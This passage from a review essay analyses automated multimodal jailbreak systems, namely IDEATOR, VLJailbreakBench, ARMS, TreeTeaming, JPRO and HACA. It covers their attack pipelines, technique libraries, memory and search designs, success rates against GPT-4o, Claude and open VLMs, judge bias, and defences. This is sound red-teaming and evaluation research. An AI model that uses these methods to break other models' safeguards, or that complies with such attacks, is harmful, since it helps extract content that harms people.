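The researchers give a theoretical argument for why IDEATOR should do at least as well as MM-SafetyBench. Some of IDEATOR's images look much like MM-SafetyBench's, with the dangerous phrase written into a relevant picture, and others use role-play or emotional appeals. With unlimited search, IDEATOR would eventually produce all of these attacks, so it should succeed wherever any of them would. They add that if the types of attack succeed independently of one another, the combined rate is

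ASR = 1 − (1 − ASR₁)(1 − ASR₂) … (1 − ASRₙ)

The first part of the argument is reasonable, but it applies only to unlimited search, and IDEATOR was behind when it had one attempt. The attempts are also probably not independent, since some goals are harder than others. Seven independent attempts with a 45% chance each would succeed on more than 98% of goals, but the observed rate was 85%.

The team also tested IDEATOR on 40 harmful instructions from the 2023 work on visual adversarial examples. Its success rate was 100% for attacks on people's identity, 93% for violence and crime, 89% for disinformation and 67% for threats to humanity. The plain instructions had success rates between 31% and 57%. With so few instructions per category, the ranking of categories isn't very reliable.

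### Text, images and both

To see what the pictures contribute, the researchers tested the attacker's text and images separately. The average query counts come from the same experiment:

| What the attacker supplied | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 86% | 7.46 |
| Image only | 85% | 5.84 |
| Text and image | 94% | 5.34 |

Text-only and image-only attacks were about equally effective, but they failed on different subjects. The target was more likely to reject text-only attacks on crime-related topics, which the researchers attribute to the safety training of the underlying language model. Image-only attacks were worse at eliciting hate speech or content about self-harm. A combined attack can therefore succeed on some goals where text or images alone would fail.

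Combining them added eight or nine points, much less than a larger search did. The average query counts are harder to interpret. If they include failures at 21 queries each, as the 5.34 seems to, the combined attack has the lowest average partly because it failed least often. In that case, image-only attacks would have needed the fewest queries when they succeeded, about 3.2 compared with 4.3 for the combined attack.

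MiniGPT-4 is also an easy target for this kind of test, since it gave harmful answers to a third of the plain requests. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how text and images compare on newer models.

### Sending the same attacks to other models

The team then sent the pairs that IDEATOR had created against MiniGPT-4 to three other open VLMs. On some of the models, they also tried AdaShield-S, a defence that aims to protect VLMs from structure-based attacks, such as those that put harmful words into an image.

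| Target | No attack | MM-SafetyBench | IDEATOR | IDEATOR with AdaShield-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 35% | 66% | 94% | 84% |
| LLaVA (Llama 2) | 7% | 46% | 82% | 73% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 12% | 29% | 88% | 87% |
| Chameleon | 16% | 22% | 75% | not reported |

These results are striking because image attacks often don't transfer well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, 2025) found that images optimised with gradients on one VLM rarely work on another, because they exploit numerical details of a particular model. IDEATOR's images are ordinary pictures with a recognisable meaning, so any model that can interpret the picture and the story around it may respond in the same way. Chameleon's architecture is quite different from MiniGPT-4's, but IDEATOR still succeeded on 75% of the goals against it.

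The LLaVA result is also surprising because this version uses Llama 2, one of the models that resisted much stronger attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' text-only tests. Its safety training blocked all but 7% of plain requests but failed against most of IDEATOR's attacks. The added image might explain the difference from the text-only results, or the further training that turned Llama 2 into a VLM might have weakened its refusals, as *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* suggests can happen. Neither explanation is certain, because the two sets of tests also used different requests and judged answers differently.

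The transfer rate depends on how many saved pairs the new target receives for each goal. IDEATOR saves up to 21, and sending all of them is another form of best-of-N. The three new targets were also open models of roughly MiniGPT-4's generation, so these results don't test what happens when the target is much stronger than the attacker.

AdaShield-S lowered IDEATOR's success rate by one to ten percentage points. It was far more effective against MM-SafetyBench on two of the three models, cutting the benchmark's success rate on LLaVA from 46% to 5%. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that IDEATOR's attacks are too varied for a defence that looks for one kind of structure.

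### A benchmark in two halves

Wang, Li and colleagues used IDEATOR to build *VLJailbreakBench*, a fixed set of attacks that other evaluators can run on any VLM. They started with 916 harmful queries in 12 topics and 46 subcategories, ranging from malware and fraud to misleading health advice. Each query has one text-image pair in a base set and, with a few exceptions, three in a challenge set, for totals of 916 and 2,738 pairs.

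For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5. For the challenge set, Gemini models with their adjustable safety settings switched off attacked GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. IDEATOR describes Gemini as a stronger base model that makes jailbreaks much more effective, particularly against the better-protected commercial models.

They then tested 11 VLMs on both sets, with a Gemini model as the judge. All the scores describe versions from February 2025, so they are not a guide to the models that the same companies offer now. These five show the main patterns:

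| Target | Base set | Challenge set | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.85% | 72.21% | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% | 38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% | 36 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% | 19 |

These success rates are the share of ready-made samples that worked, so they can't be compared with the 94% from the first experiment, where the attacker had up to 21 attempts at each goal and could adapt to the target's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates correspond to 10 of the 916 base samples and about 538 of the 2,738 challenge samples. Counting a query as broken if any of its three challenge samples worked would give a higher rate for every model whose successes are spread over many queries.

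### What changed besides the attacker

Every model in the table did worse on the challenge set. Gemini's greater ability may explain this, but the two sets also differ in the target the attacker practised on, the image generator, the size of the search and the filtering of the finished samples.

The change of target may matter a good deal, because an attacker that tests its attacks on LLaVA-1.5 can succeed with crude ones that a better-protected model will probably refuse. GPT-4o mini would refuse many of these during the search, so the attacks that remain have already got past a commercial model's safety training. MiniGPT-4 might also have produced a harder set if it had tested its attacks on GPT-4o mini, although it might have found too few successful attacks to fill a set.

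Changing only the search size changed the ASR by 49 points in the first experiment. Filtering can have a similar effect, because the success rate on a benchmark depends on which samples its builders keep. A better image generator could also make attacks more successful, for instance by drawing legible words. The published results don't separate any of these effects from the effect of using Gemini.

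*IDEATOR* contains no comparison that changes only the attacker. A fairly simple experiment could isolate the attacker's effect. Researchers would have both attackers target GPT-4o mini with the same queries, image generator, number of attempts and filter, then test the resulting samples on models not used to make them. Repeating the experiment with LLaVA-1.5 as the practice target would show whether a stronger attacker helps only when the target is hard to break.

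The base set provides some evidence about how a weak attacker performs against stronger targets. In the supplement to *IDEATOR*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most vulnerable of all 11 models, with 53.38% of the samples succeeding against it, even though MiniGPT-4 is much less capable and had developed the attacks on another model. There is no figure for how often Gemini 2.0 Flash would have answered the plain queries, so the attacks may explain only part of that result.

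Within a family, the larger model usually resisted attacks better. On the base set, the attack success rate was 8.52% for GPT-4o and 14.85% for GPT-4o mini. It was 7.97% for the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 14.85% for the 11-billion version. This fits Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable targets are harder to attack. The pattern did not hold between families. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted attacks less well than MiniGPT-v2, an old and much weaker open model, so a developer's approach to safety seems to matter more here than general capability.

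GPT-4o also gave harmful answers disproportionately often on political topics, which account for 72 of the 916 base samples but 19 of its 78 harmful answers. Excluding them would lower its rate of harmful answers from 8.5% to 7.0%.

### Reading the challenge-set scores

GPT-4o mini has the highest rate in the table above because the researchers built the challenge set from samples that had already succeeded against it. On the base set, GPT-4o mini was less than half as vulnerable as Qwen2-VL, but on the challenge set it was slightly more vulnerable. This change in order mostly reflects how the researchers chose the samples, so the 72.21% is not a sound basis for ranking GPT-4o mini against other models.

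Even so, 28% of the samples failed on the model used to select them. Either the selection let through some attacks that didn't work, or attacks that work once often fail when repeated. The second is probably at least part of the reason, since models can give different answers to the same input.

GPT-4o comes from the same developer as GPT-4o mini and may share some of its weaknesses, so the selection could have inflated GPT-4o's 46.31% as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a cleaner comparison because Anthropic built it and it had no role in writing, selecting or judging the samples. Its increase from about 1% to about 20% is good evidence that the challenge set is harder in general, not only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also remained the most resistant model in the table by a wide margin.

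Attacks in the challenge set succeeded less often against MiniGPT-v2 (55.25%) than against Qwen2-VL (71.40%), though the two models were almost level on the base set. The gap is more likely to come from MiniGPT-v2 sometimes failing to follow the attack than from better protection. The challenge samples often require the target to interpret symbols in a picture and connect them to an elaborate story. A weak model may miss the connection and give a useless answer, which counts as a failed attack.

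If this explanation is right, a stronger attacker can sometimes do worse against a weak target, because it writes attacks that the target doesn't understand. An adaptive attacker could notice the problem and simplify its prompts, but the samples in a fixed benchmark can't change. Evaluators should read some of a weak model's answers to failed attacks before they call it robust, because a low success rate could mean either that the model refused or only that it was confused.

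Another difficulty is that Gemini models wrote the challenge attacks, a Gemini model judged the answers, and three Gemini models were among the targets. An attack disguised well enough to succeed against a Gemini target might also mislead a Gemini judge, which would make the measured success rate too low. Or the judge might find harm too readily in answers to scenarios written by its own model family. Rescoring a sample of the answers with human raters or a judge from another developer would show which error is more common. This problem affects comparisons between Gemini and other models most, but a biased judge could distort any of the scores.

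### A capable attacker that will do the work

IDEATOR describes a strong attacker as critical but acknowledges a trade-off between a model's capability and its willingness to attack. Permissive models such as Vicuna write less sophisticated attacks than more capable commercial models, which may refuse to write any. For the main experiments, the researchers accepted a weaker attacker, MiniGPT-4, because its public weights let them adjust its instructions and output format and let others repeat the work.

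IDEATOR avoided part of the trade-off in its challenge set by using Gemini, which was much more capable than MiniGPT-4 and had safety settings that users could change. The team chose Gemini as a strong model that would also generate attacks, without testing every strong model to find the best attacker. The attackers used for the two sets therefore differ in both ability and willingness to comply.

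This makes the method depend on a company's decisions. If Google tightened the settings or trained a later Gemini model to refuse red-teaming, the newer, more capable model could be the worse attacker. Outsiders can't alter a closed model the way Panfilov and colleagues altered their open-weight attackers. An evaluator who has to use closed attackers can at least report how often each one refuses, separately from the success rate of the attacks it does write.

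The early version of *IDEATOR* also describes a plan to build a specialised attacker by fine-tuning a model on known jailbreaks, then improving it with reinforcement learning. This model would be designed to write attacks without refusing, and it might not need to be the most capable model available.

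## ARMS: an agent that succeeds against stronger targets

IDEATOR's benchmark doesn't isolate the attacker's effect, because other things changed along with the attacker. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from GALA's, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker in all its main tests. It ran GPT-4o in its own scaffold and compared the results with those of an earlier system that used the same model. In the new scaffold, GPT-4o scored above 90% on StrongREJECT requests against three newer models from Anthropic.

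### From a risk definition to an attack

ARMS can start from a specific harmful request, as PAIR and IDEATOR do. It can also start from a risk definition, such as a description of a practice that a law prohibits. In that case, a language model writes requests that fall under the definition, and a filter keeps a varied set of them. This helps evaluators who have a regulation to test against but no list of requests.

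Chen and colleagues took risk definitions from three sources and generated five requests for each category: 65 based on the EU AI Act, 50 on the OWASP list of security risks in web applications, and 80 on a 2025 report from FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. They also used requests from three existing benchmarks, including 60 from StrongREJECT.

For each request, the attacker has up to 30 steps. At each step, it writes out its reasoning, then either applies a technique from a library to produce text and images or sends what it has prepared to the target. GPT-4o also serves as the judge, scoring the target's answer and explaining the score. The attacker uses this feedback to plan its next step. The search ends when the judge gives the highest score or the steps run out.

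The attacker always uses its first step on a technique, so it can query the target at most 29 times and usually does so less often. One query can contain a whole conversation, so the number of queries understates how many messages the target receives. The judge scores only the last answer in each conversation.

The library holds 17 techniques, 11 of them new, in five families: visual context cloaking, typographic transformation, visual multi-turn escalation, visual reasoning hijacking and visual perturbation. Each technique is a separate tool, so other researchers can add one without rebuilding the system. The attacker can apply one technique to the output of another, or combine the text from one with the image from another.

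### Memory and exploration

ARMS stores past attempts in a grid, with risk categories along one side and techniques along the other. Each cell holds one attempt, which a new one replaces only if the judge scored it higher. The grid prevents one successful technique from filling the memory. For a new request, ARMS retrieves the three stored attempts most similar in risk category and wording and shows them to the attacker as examples.

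An attacker that always copied past successes would stop finding new ones, so ARMS sometimes withholds the examples. The chance of this on the i-th request is

ε_i = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) × e^(−λ(i − 1))

Chen and colleagues set the highest chance, ε_max, to 1.0, the lowest, ε_min, to 0.1 and the decay rate λ to 1.0. The first few values are:

| Request | Chance of working without memory |
|---|---|
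| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 11% |

The chance of working without memory falls quickly. By the fifth request, the attacker uses its memory 88% of the time, even though the memory contains attempts at no more than four requests. In a run of 60 requests, it would work without memory on only about seven. The formula also depends on the number of requests and not on how full the grid is, so exploration declines just as fast in a run with many risk categories as in a run with few.

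On StrongREJECT requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ARMS scored 95.2% with its standard settings and 89.4% when it retrieved no examples. It scored 86.0% with λ set to zero, which keeps the chance of working without memory at 100%. According to the formula, the last two versions are the same system, since neither ever uses its memory, so the 3.4-point difference is a rough guide to how much scores vary between runs. Memory seems to add about six to nine points.

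Memory also carries what the attacker learns from one request to the next, which the attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested couldn't do.

### Results with one attacker

The comparison system, X-Teaming, uses several cooperating agents to plan and run a conversation that leads the target towards a harmful answer. It sends only text. Chen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o as the attacker model and otherwise kept its default settings. These are the results on StrongREJECT:

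| Target | Plain request | X-Teaming | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 20.2% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3% | 72.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 57.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 1.5% | 65.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 86.5% | 93.1% |
| InternVL3-38B (open) | 3.1% | 82.7% | 98.5% |

With the same attacker model, switching from X-Teaming to ARMS raised the attack success rate by 60 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36 points on Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference was less than seven points on GPT-4o, where X-Teaming already did well. An evaluator who had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with X-Teaming would have greatly overestimated its safety.

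The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only ARMS can send images. The researchers also ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.8 in ARMS and 0 in X-Teaming. A higher temperature makes a model's output more varied, which helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed. On the GPT-4o target, a breakdown by number of queries shows a much smaller advantage for ARMS. It led by 36.9% to 31.5% after one query, but X-Teaming was slightly ahead after four, and the two were almost level at about 81% after five. The researchers give no such breakdown for the Claude models, where the final scores were furthest apart.

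The abstract of *ARMS* reports an average improvement of 52.1% over existing methods. That figure matches the average improvement over X-Teaming on Claude 4 Sonnet alone, measured in percentage points across all six sets of requests. The corresponding average is about 24 points on GPT-4o and 64 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The published EU AI Act and OWASP scores for Claude 4 Sonnet are also probably swapped for every method except ARMS. The EU AI Act test has 65 requests and the OWASP test has 50, and each percentage should correspond to a whole number of requests. The paper gives X-Teaming 13.8% on OWASP, which would be 6.9 requests out of 50 but matches 9 out of 65. It gives plain requests 22% on the EU AI Act, which would be 14.3 out of 65 but is exactly 11 out of 50. If the scores are swapped, X-Teaming reached 13.8% on the EU AI Act and 40% on OWASP, compared with 75.4% and 96.0% for ARMS.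 The baselines for Claude 4 Opus have the same problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant target even though it was the oldest of the four Claude models. ARMS used an average of 19.6 steps on it, compared with 12.4 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.9 on Claude 4 Sonnet. The usual pattern of more capable models being harder to attack doesn't hold within this family.

### The conflict with the text-only curve

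Under the capability curve, an attacker weaker than its target should do poorly, and GPT-4o seems weaker than the Claude 4 models. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the version of GPT-4o used in ARMS scored 46.0%, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Claude 4 Opus scored 79.6% with its reasoning mode on, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The reasoning mode accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

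Predicting the exact success rate would require MMLU-Pro scores for both models, but the curve still gives an upper limit. For two equal models it predicts a success rate of either 31% or 80%, depending on how one reads the published value of −0.79, and a lower rate if the attacker is weaker. ARMS scored 90.2% against Claude 4 Opus, which is above both limits. If the right limit is 31%, the curve is badly wrong for ARMS, but if it is 80%, the conflict is fairly mild, because individual targets in the text-only study differed from one another by much more than ten points.

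Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of ARMS and measured the effect on StrongREJECT requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests help to explain why it does so well:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Full ARMS | 95.2% |
| Attacker can't see the images | 92.1% |
| No examples from memory | 89.4% |
| Text-only techniques | 88.5% |
| Every technique on its own, best answer kept | 84.0% |
| Attacker doesn't write out its reasoning | 82.9% |
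| Qwen3-235B as attacker | 80.6% |
| X-Teaming | 72.1% |
| Best single technique | 49.4% |

Sending images to the target explains only a small part of the result, since ARMS still scored 88.5% without them. Against GPT-4o, the score fell by a similar amount, from 93.1% to 85.4%. Text alone was enough for most requests, though images may be indispensable for some. Chen and colleagues go further, concluding that images are indispensable for exposing deeper weaknesses. The text-only test may also have used fewer requests, because its 73.1% score on the EU AI Act is impossible with 65 requests but fits 19 out of 26.

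The library of techniques seems to matter more. The researchers tried every technique separately on each request, with no agent to choose or revise anything, and kept the highest score. This gave 84.0%, although no single technique scored above 49.4%. Different techniques evidently work on different requests, so a varied library is likely to contain one that works. The agent's choices and revisions added about 11 points. Panfilov and colleagues tested only four methods, so their curve may describe attackers with fewer techniques.

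ARMS scores much higher when it can make many attempts. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score was 25% after the first query and passed 80% by the tenth step. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 14% to 80% over the full 30 steps. But the number of attempts doesn't explain why ARMS does better than the curve predicts, because the attackers the curve is based on had 24 or 25 attempts per request, about as many as ARMS can make.

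The judge is a more serious concern. GPT-4o guides the attack, decides when it has succeeded and produces the final score, so if it wrongly judges an attempt successful, the search ends and the attempt counts as a success. Chen and colleagues had people rescore 50 StrongREJECT answers, and their scores matched GPT-4o's exactly on 43. They don't report whether GPT-4o's other seven scores were too high or too low. Even if all seven were useless answers that GPT-4o had rated as perfect, and it made the same errors at the same rate with Claude 4 Sonnet, the 93.3% for that model would fall to about 79%, still well above X-Teaming's score. A lenient judge could have inflated the results, but it probably doesn't account for all of ARMS's lead over X-Teaming.

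The choice of judge had a larger effect on the EU AI Act requests. When GPT-4o attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded on 76.9% of them with GPT-4o as the judge and on 100% with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers think o3-mini gave the attacker better guidance. O3-mini doesn't seem to be more lenient in general, because when both judges scored the same answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they gave the highest mark almost equally often. But the attacker may also have kept trying until it found answers that o3-mini overrates, and humans would need to score the final answers to rule that out.

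The StrongREJECT figures are average scores, not the share of requests that succeeded, so they aren't quite comparable to the rates on the curve. In a separate check, GPT-4o scored 60 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving 47 the highest score and 58 at least 0.75 out of 1. The success rate could be 78% or 97%, depending on the threshold. Either would be high for a weaker attacker, so the averaging doesn't remove the conflict.

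The choice of requests might explain some of the difference. On HEx-PHI and Do-Not-Answer, two other collections of harmful requests, ARMS succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.3% and 65.0% of the time. It still beat X-Teaming, which reached 38.2% and 31.7%, but its success rates were almost 30 points lower than on StrongREJECT. Panfilov and colleagues used HarmBench requests and gave every target the standard system prompt from Llama 2, which kept success on plain requests low. Chen and colleagues don't mention adding such a prompt.

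The two studies can both be right. Better attack methods already shifted the curve in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, and ARMS looks like a large shift of the same kind, mainly because of its varied library, use of feedback and memory. If so, the curve would still describe how success changes with the attacker's ability within one scaffold, but its predicted percentages wouldn't apply to an untested scaffold. Running ARMS with several of Panfilov and colleagues' attackers against one target would show whether the slope is the same.

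### The comparison of attacker models

Chen and colleagues tried other attackers in ARMS. When they replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the score against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.2% to 80.6%. They take this as confirmation that a stronger multimodal attacker is crucial.

One problem with this reading is that Qwen3-235B is a text model, so it couldn't see the images its techniques produced. It should be compared with the version of GPT-4o that couldn't see them either, which scored 92.1%. That makes the difference 11.5 points instead of 14.6.

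Qwen3-235B is also not the weaker model by the usual measures. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares it with the same version of GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode off |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 52.2 | 62.5 |

Alibaba's own team published these scores, so some caution is reasonable, but a 17-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is hard to dismiss. The model that scored higher on these benchmarks was the worse attacker, which is the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

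Qwen3-235B may simply be a poor attacker. It was by far the weakest of the four that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, often because it told the target what it was planning. Targets also refused 2,003 times in its conversations, compared with 801 to 1,236 times for each of the other three attackers. ARMS hides the attacker's reasoning from the target, which should prevent the worst of these mistakes, but it also requires the attacker to follow long instructions, keep to a strict output format and copy material correctly between steps. Chen and colleagues presumably developed those instructions with GPT-4o, their default attacker. They also ran a compressed version of Qwen3-235B, and they don't report how often it refused to attack or broke the format.

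The model now has a vision version. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives its MMLU-Pro score in reasoning mode as 83.8, close to the 84.4 of a comparable text-only version. Running ARMS with each version would show how much vision helps an attacker, since their general ability is nearly the same.

GPT-4o's score fell by only 3.1 points when it could no longer see the images, which is about the difference between the two versions of ARMS without memory. IDEATOR is designed to check its images, but the techniques in ARMS produce images predictably, so the attacker probably has less need to look at them.

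Written reasoning mattered more, as GPT-4o lost 12.3 points without the instruction to reason before each step. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, so an attacker can benefit from planning without being a reasoning model like those Hagendorff and colleagues tested.

Another experiment gives better evidence about the attacker's strength, though the researchers ran it to test the judge. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker and kept GPT-4o as the target and judge. Both attackers can see images. The StrongREJECT score rose from 93.1% to 99.4%, and success on the 65 EU AI Act requests rose from 76.9% to 92.3%, or about ten more requests. *ARMS* doesn't report general benchmark scores for the two attackers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer and usually ranks higher.

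This result supports the view that a stronger attacker helps even in an elaborate scaffold, but it compares only two attackers on one target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might also have done better for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as following the instructions more closely or coming from a different developer than the target.

### Four sizes of one target

If the capability gap matters, the same attacker should do better against a small model than against a large one from the same family. Chen and colleagues attacked four sizes of InternVL3, a family of open VLMs, with GPT-4o. Averaging their results over the risk categories gives:

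| Target | StrongREJECT | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 98.8% | 90.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3-14B | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.5% | 87.7% |

Every score is above 87%, and there is no clear trend with size. Nearly every attack succeeds, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, so these scores don't rule out an effect of the gap. On the logit scale that Panfilov and colleagues used, moving from 95% to 99% is as large a step as moving from 50% to 84%. But with 60 requests, moving from 95% to 99% takes only a little over two more successes, which could easily be chance.

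The targets differ much more in the early steps of the attack. After the first query, the StrongREJECT score was 76% against InternVL3-2B, compared with 25% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By step 30, the scores against InternVL3-2B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were only four points apart. Scores against the larger InternVL3 models also took a few steps longer to reach their final level than scores against the smallest, which is consistent with an effect of the capability gap. Evaluators comparing attackers or targets should therefore report success after one, five and ten queries as well as at the end, or use requests hard enough that many attacks fail.

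### Training a model on the attacks

Chen and colleagues collected successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o into ARMS-BENCH, a dataset of about 30,000 examples in 51 risk categories. They replaced each harmful answer with a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request, so developers can use the examples for safety training. A separate set of 1,020 attacks is a fixed benchmark.

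Fixed attacks can have very different success rates from live ones. On the EU AI Act part of the benchmark, 48.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 75.4% when ARMS could adapt to it. Against GPT-4o, the fixed attacks did better, succeeding 89.2% of the time compared with 76.9% for live attacks. The likely reason is that many of the fixed attacks had first worked on GPT-4o itself, the same selection effect as with GPT-4o mini in IDEATOR's challenge set.

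To test the training data, the team fine-tuned InternVL3-38B on 2,000 examples from ARMS-BENCH and 4,000 harmless examples. They trained two other versions for comparison, one on harmless examples alone and one with 2,000 examples from JailbreakV, an existing safety dataset. MMMU-Pro in the last column is a general test of understanding images and text:

| Training | ARMS, StrongREJECT | ARMS, EU AI Act | X-Teaming, StrongREJECT | X-Teaming, EU AI Act | MMMU-Pro |
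|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 87.7% | 82.7% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| Harmless only | 95.0% | 89.2% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| With JailbreakV | 98.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| With ARMS-BENCH | 69.6% | 29.2% | 17.3% | 3.1% | 40.5% |

Training on ARMS-BENCH cut ARMS's score from 98.5% to 69.6% on StrongREJECT and from 87.7% to 29.2% on the EU AI Act requests. Some of the difference comes from the scoring. StrongREJECT gives partial credit for partly harmful answers, whereas an EU AI Act attack succeeds only if the answer receives the highest mark, so a model that has learned to hold back the worst details would improve more on the EU AI Act test.

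The drop in X-Teaming's score is better evidence than the drop in ARMS's score that the model learned something general. ARMS's attacks at test time use the same techniques as the training examples, so the model could have learned to recognise them. X-Teaming attacks in a different way, and its score on StrongREJECT fell from 82.7% to 17.3%. Training on JailbreakV did not protect the model against either system. On the same requests, it lowered the score of a simpler attack, which shuffles words and parts of images, from 67.7% to 20.6%, but training on ARMS-BENCH lowered that score to zero.

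The training did little harm to general ability. Scores rose slightly on MMMU and MathVista and fell by 3.5 points on MMMU-Pro. Training on harmless data alone produced about a third of that drop. None of these tests measures whether the model started to refuse harmless requests that sound sensitive, which 2,000 examples of refusal could well cause. An attacker that could adapt still broke the trained model easily, with an average harmfulness score of almost 70% on StrongREJECT.

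## TreeTeaming, JPRO and HACA: pipelines that split the attack into roles

In ARMS, GPT-4o plans the attack, carries it out and judges the result. Three other systems give these jobs to separate agents, which may be different models or copies of one model with different instructions. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) separates the search for strategies from the writing of individual attacks. *JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses four agents that hold a conversation with the target. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents HACA, in which a planner combines techniques from a fixed library.

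| Role | TreeTeaming | JPRO | HACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the attack | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | a language model, not named |
| Writes the attack | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | a DeepSeek model |
| Makes the pictures | Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, OmniGen | Flux.1-dev |
| Checks the attack before use | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | none |
| Explains failures | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | none |
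| Gives the final verdict | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |

None of the three teams measured the capability gap, so the attackers and targets can only be compared roughly. Qwen2.5-72B was the strongest attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' text-only study. It is more capable than most of TreeTeaming's 12 targets, many of which are small open models, but probably weaker than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-VL-235B. In JPRO, GPT-4.1 attacked itself, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two small open models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only target that was probably stronger than GPT-4.1.

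Zhao and colleagues call HACA's attacker DeepSeek-V1 but cite the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable reasoning model, so it is unclear which model they used. Either would be weaker than GPT-5, one of the five targets.

### How TreeTeaming searches

TreeTeaming starts from a single example. The orchestrator, the agent that directs the search, writes three to six strategies and sorts them into one to three categories, which form the branches of a tree. Each strategy is a short set of instructions that a second agent, the actuator, turns into a text and an image for each harmful question, using 11 tools for generating, editing and combining images. If an attack fails, a third agent classifies the reason and the actuator tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

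In each later round, the orchestrator either refines one strategy or adds a new one. It goes through the strategies from most to least successful and refines the first that has had fewer than two refinements and whose success rate is above a threshold. If none qualifies, it writes a new strategy, in an existing category or a new one. The threshold falls as the tree grows:

threshold = max{0.4 × (1 − N / 15), 0.1}

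N is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. With five strategies in the tree, a strategy must succeed on more than 27% of questions to be refined. This threshold falls to 13% with ten strategies and stays at 10% from the twelfth strategy on. The search therefore tends to look for new strategies early and refine existing ones later. These decisions are noisy because the orchestrator has results from only 50 random questions per strategy. A strategy with a true success rate of 27% could easily score 20% or 34%.

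After the search, Li and colleagues run every strategy on the rest of SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful questions in ten categories. They report success rates of 100% against LLaVA-1.5, 87.6% against GPT-4o, 76.4% against Qwen3-VL-235B and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They define the rate as successful attacks divided by queries, which doesn't specify how they combine 15 strategies into one figure. If a question counts as a success when any strategy works, the target faces up to 75 attempts per question. If the figure is the best strategy's own rate, the target faces five, though choosing the best of 15 after seeing the results also favors a higher figure. In either case, the success rate depends heavily on the size of the search. Against Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 37% with one strategy to 79% with 15, and from 38% with one attempt per strategy to 79% with five.

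This makes the comparison with other attacks less impressive. In their limitations section, Li and colleagues argue that TreeTeaming is efficient because it refines each sample only five times, while two earlier systems needed 50 rounds, but they don't account for the number of strategies. The fixed, human-designed attacks in the comparison had five runs each, and one of them, MML, still beat TreeTeaming on GPT-4o by 97.8% to 87.6%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two attacks' results differed by six questions.

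MML is much less reliable against other models. It alters a picture in a way that the target has to reverse, which LLaVA-1.5 can't do, so MML never succeeded against it. This supports the explanation that MiniGPT-v2, a weak target, seemed to resist attacks in IDEATOR's challenge set because it didn't understand them. MML was also easier to block. The AdaShield defence reduced its success rate on GPT-4o to 53.6%, compared with 75.4% for TreeTeaming.

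### What the consistency checker does

The checker looks at the picture, the text and the strategy's description, decides whether the attack carries out the strategy, and discards it if not. Otherwise the orchestrator might abandon a good strategy because the actuator had drawn the wrong picture. Li and colleagues compared the system with and without this step:

| | Gemma-3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
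| ASR without the checker | 86.20% | 78.80% |
| ASR of the attacks it would have discarded | 28.40% | 14.60% |
| ASR with the checker | 92.00% | 87.60% |

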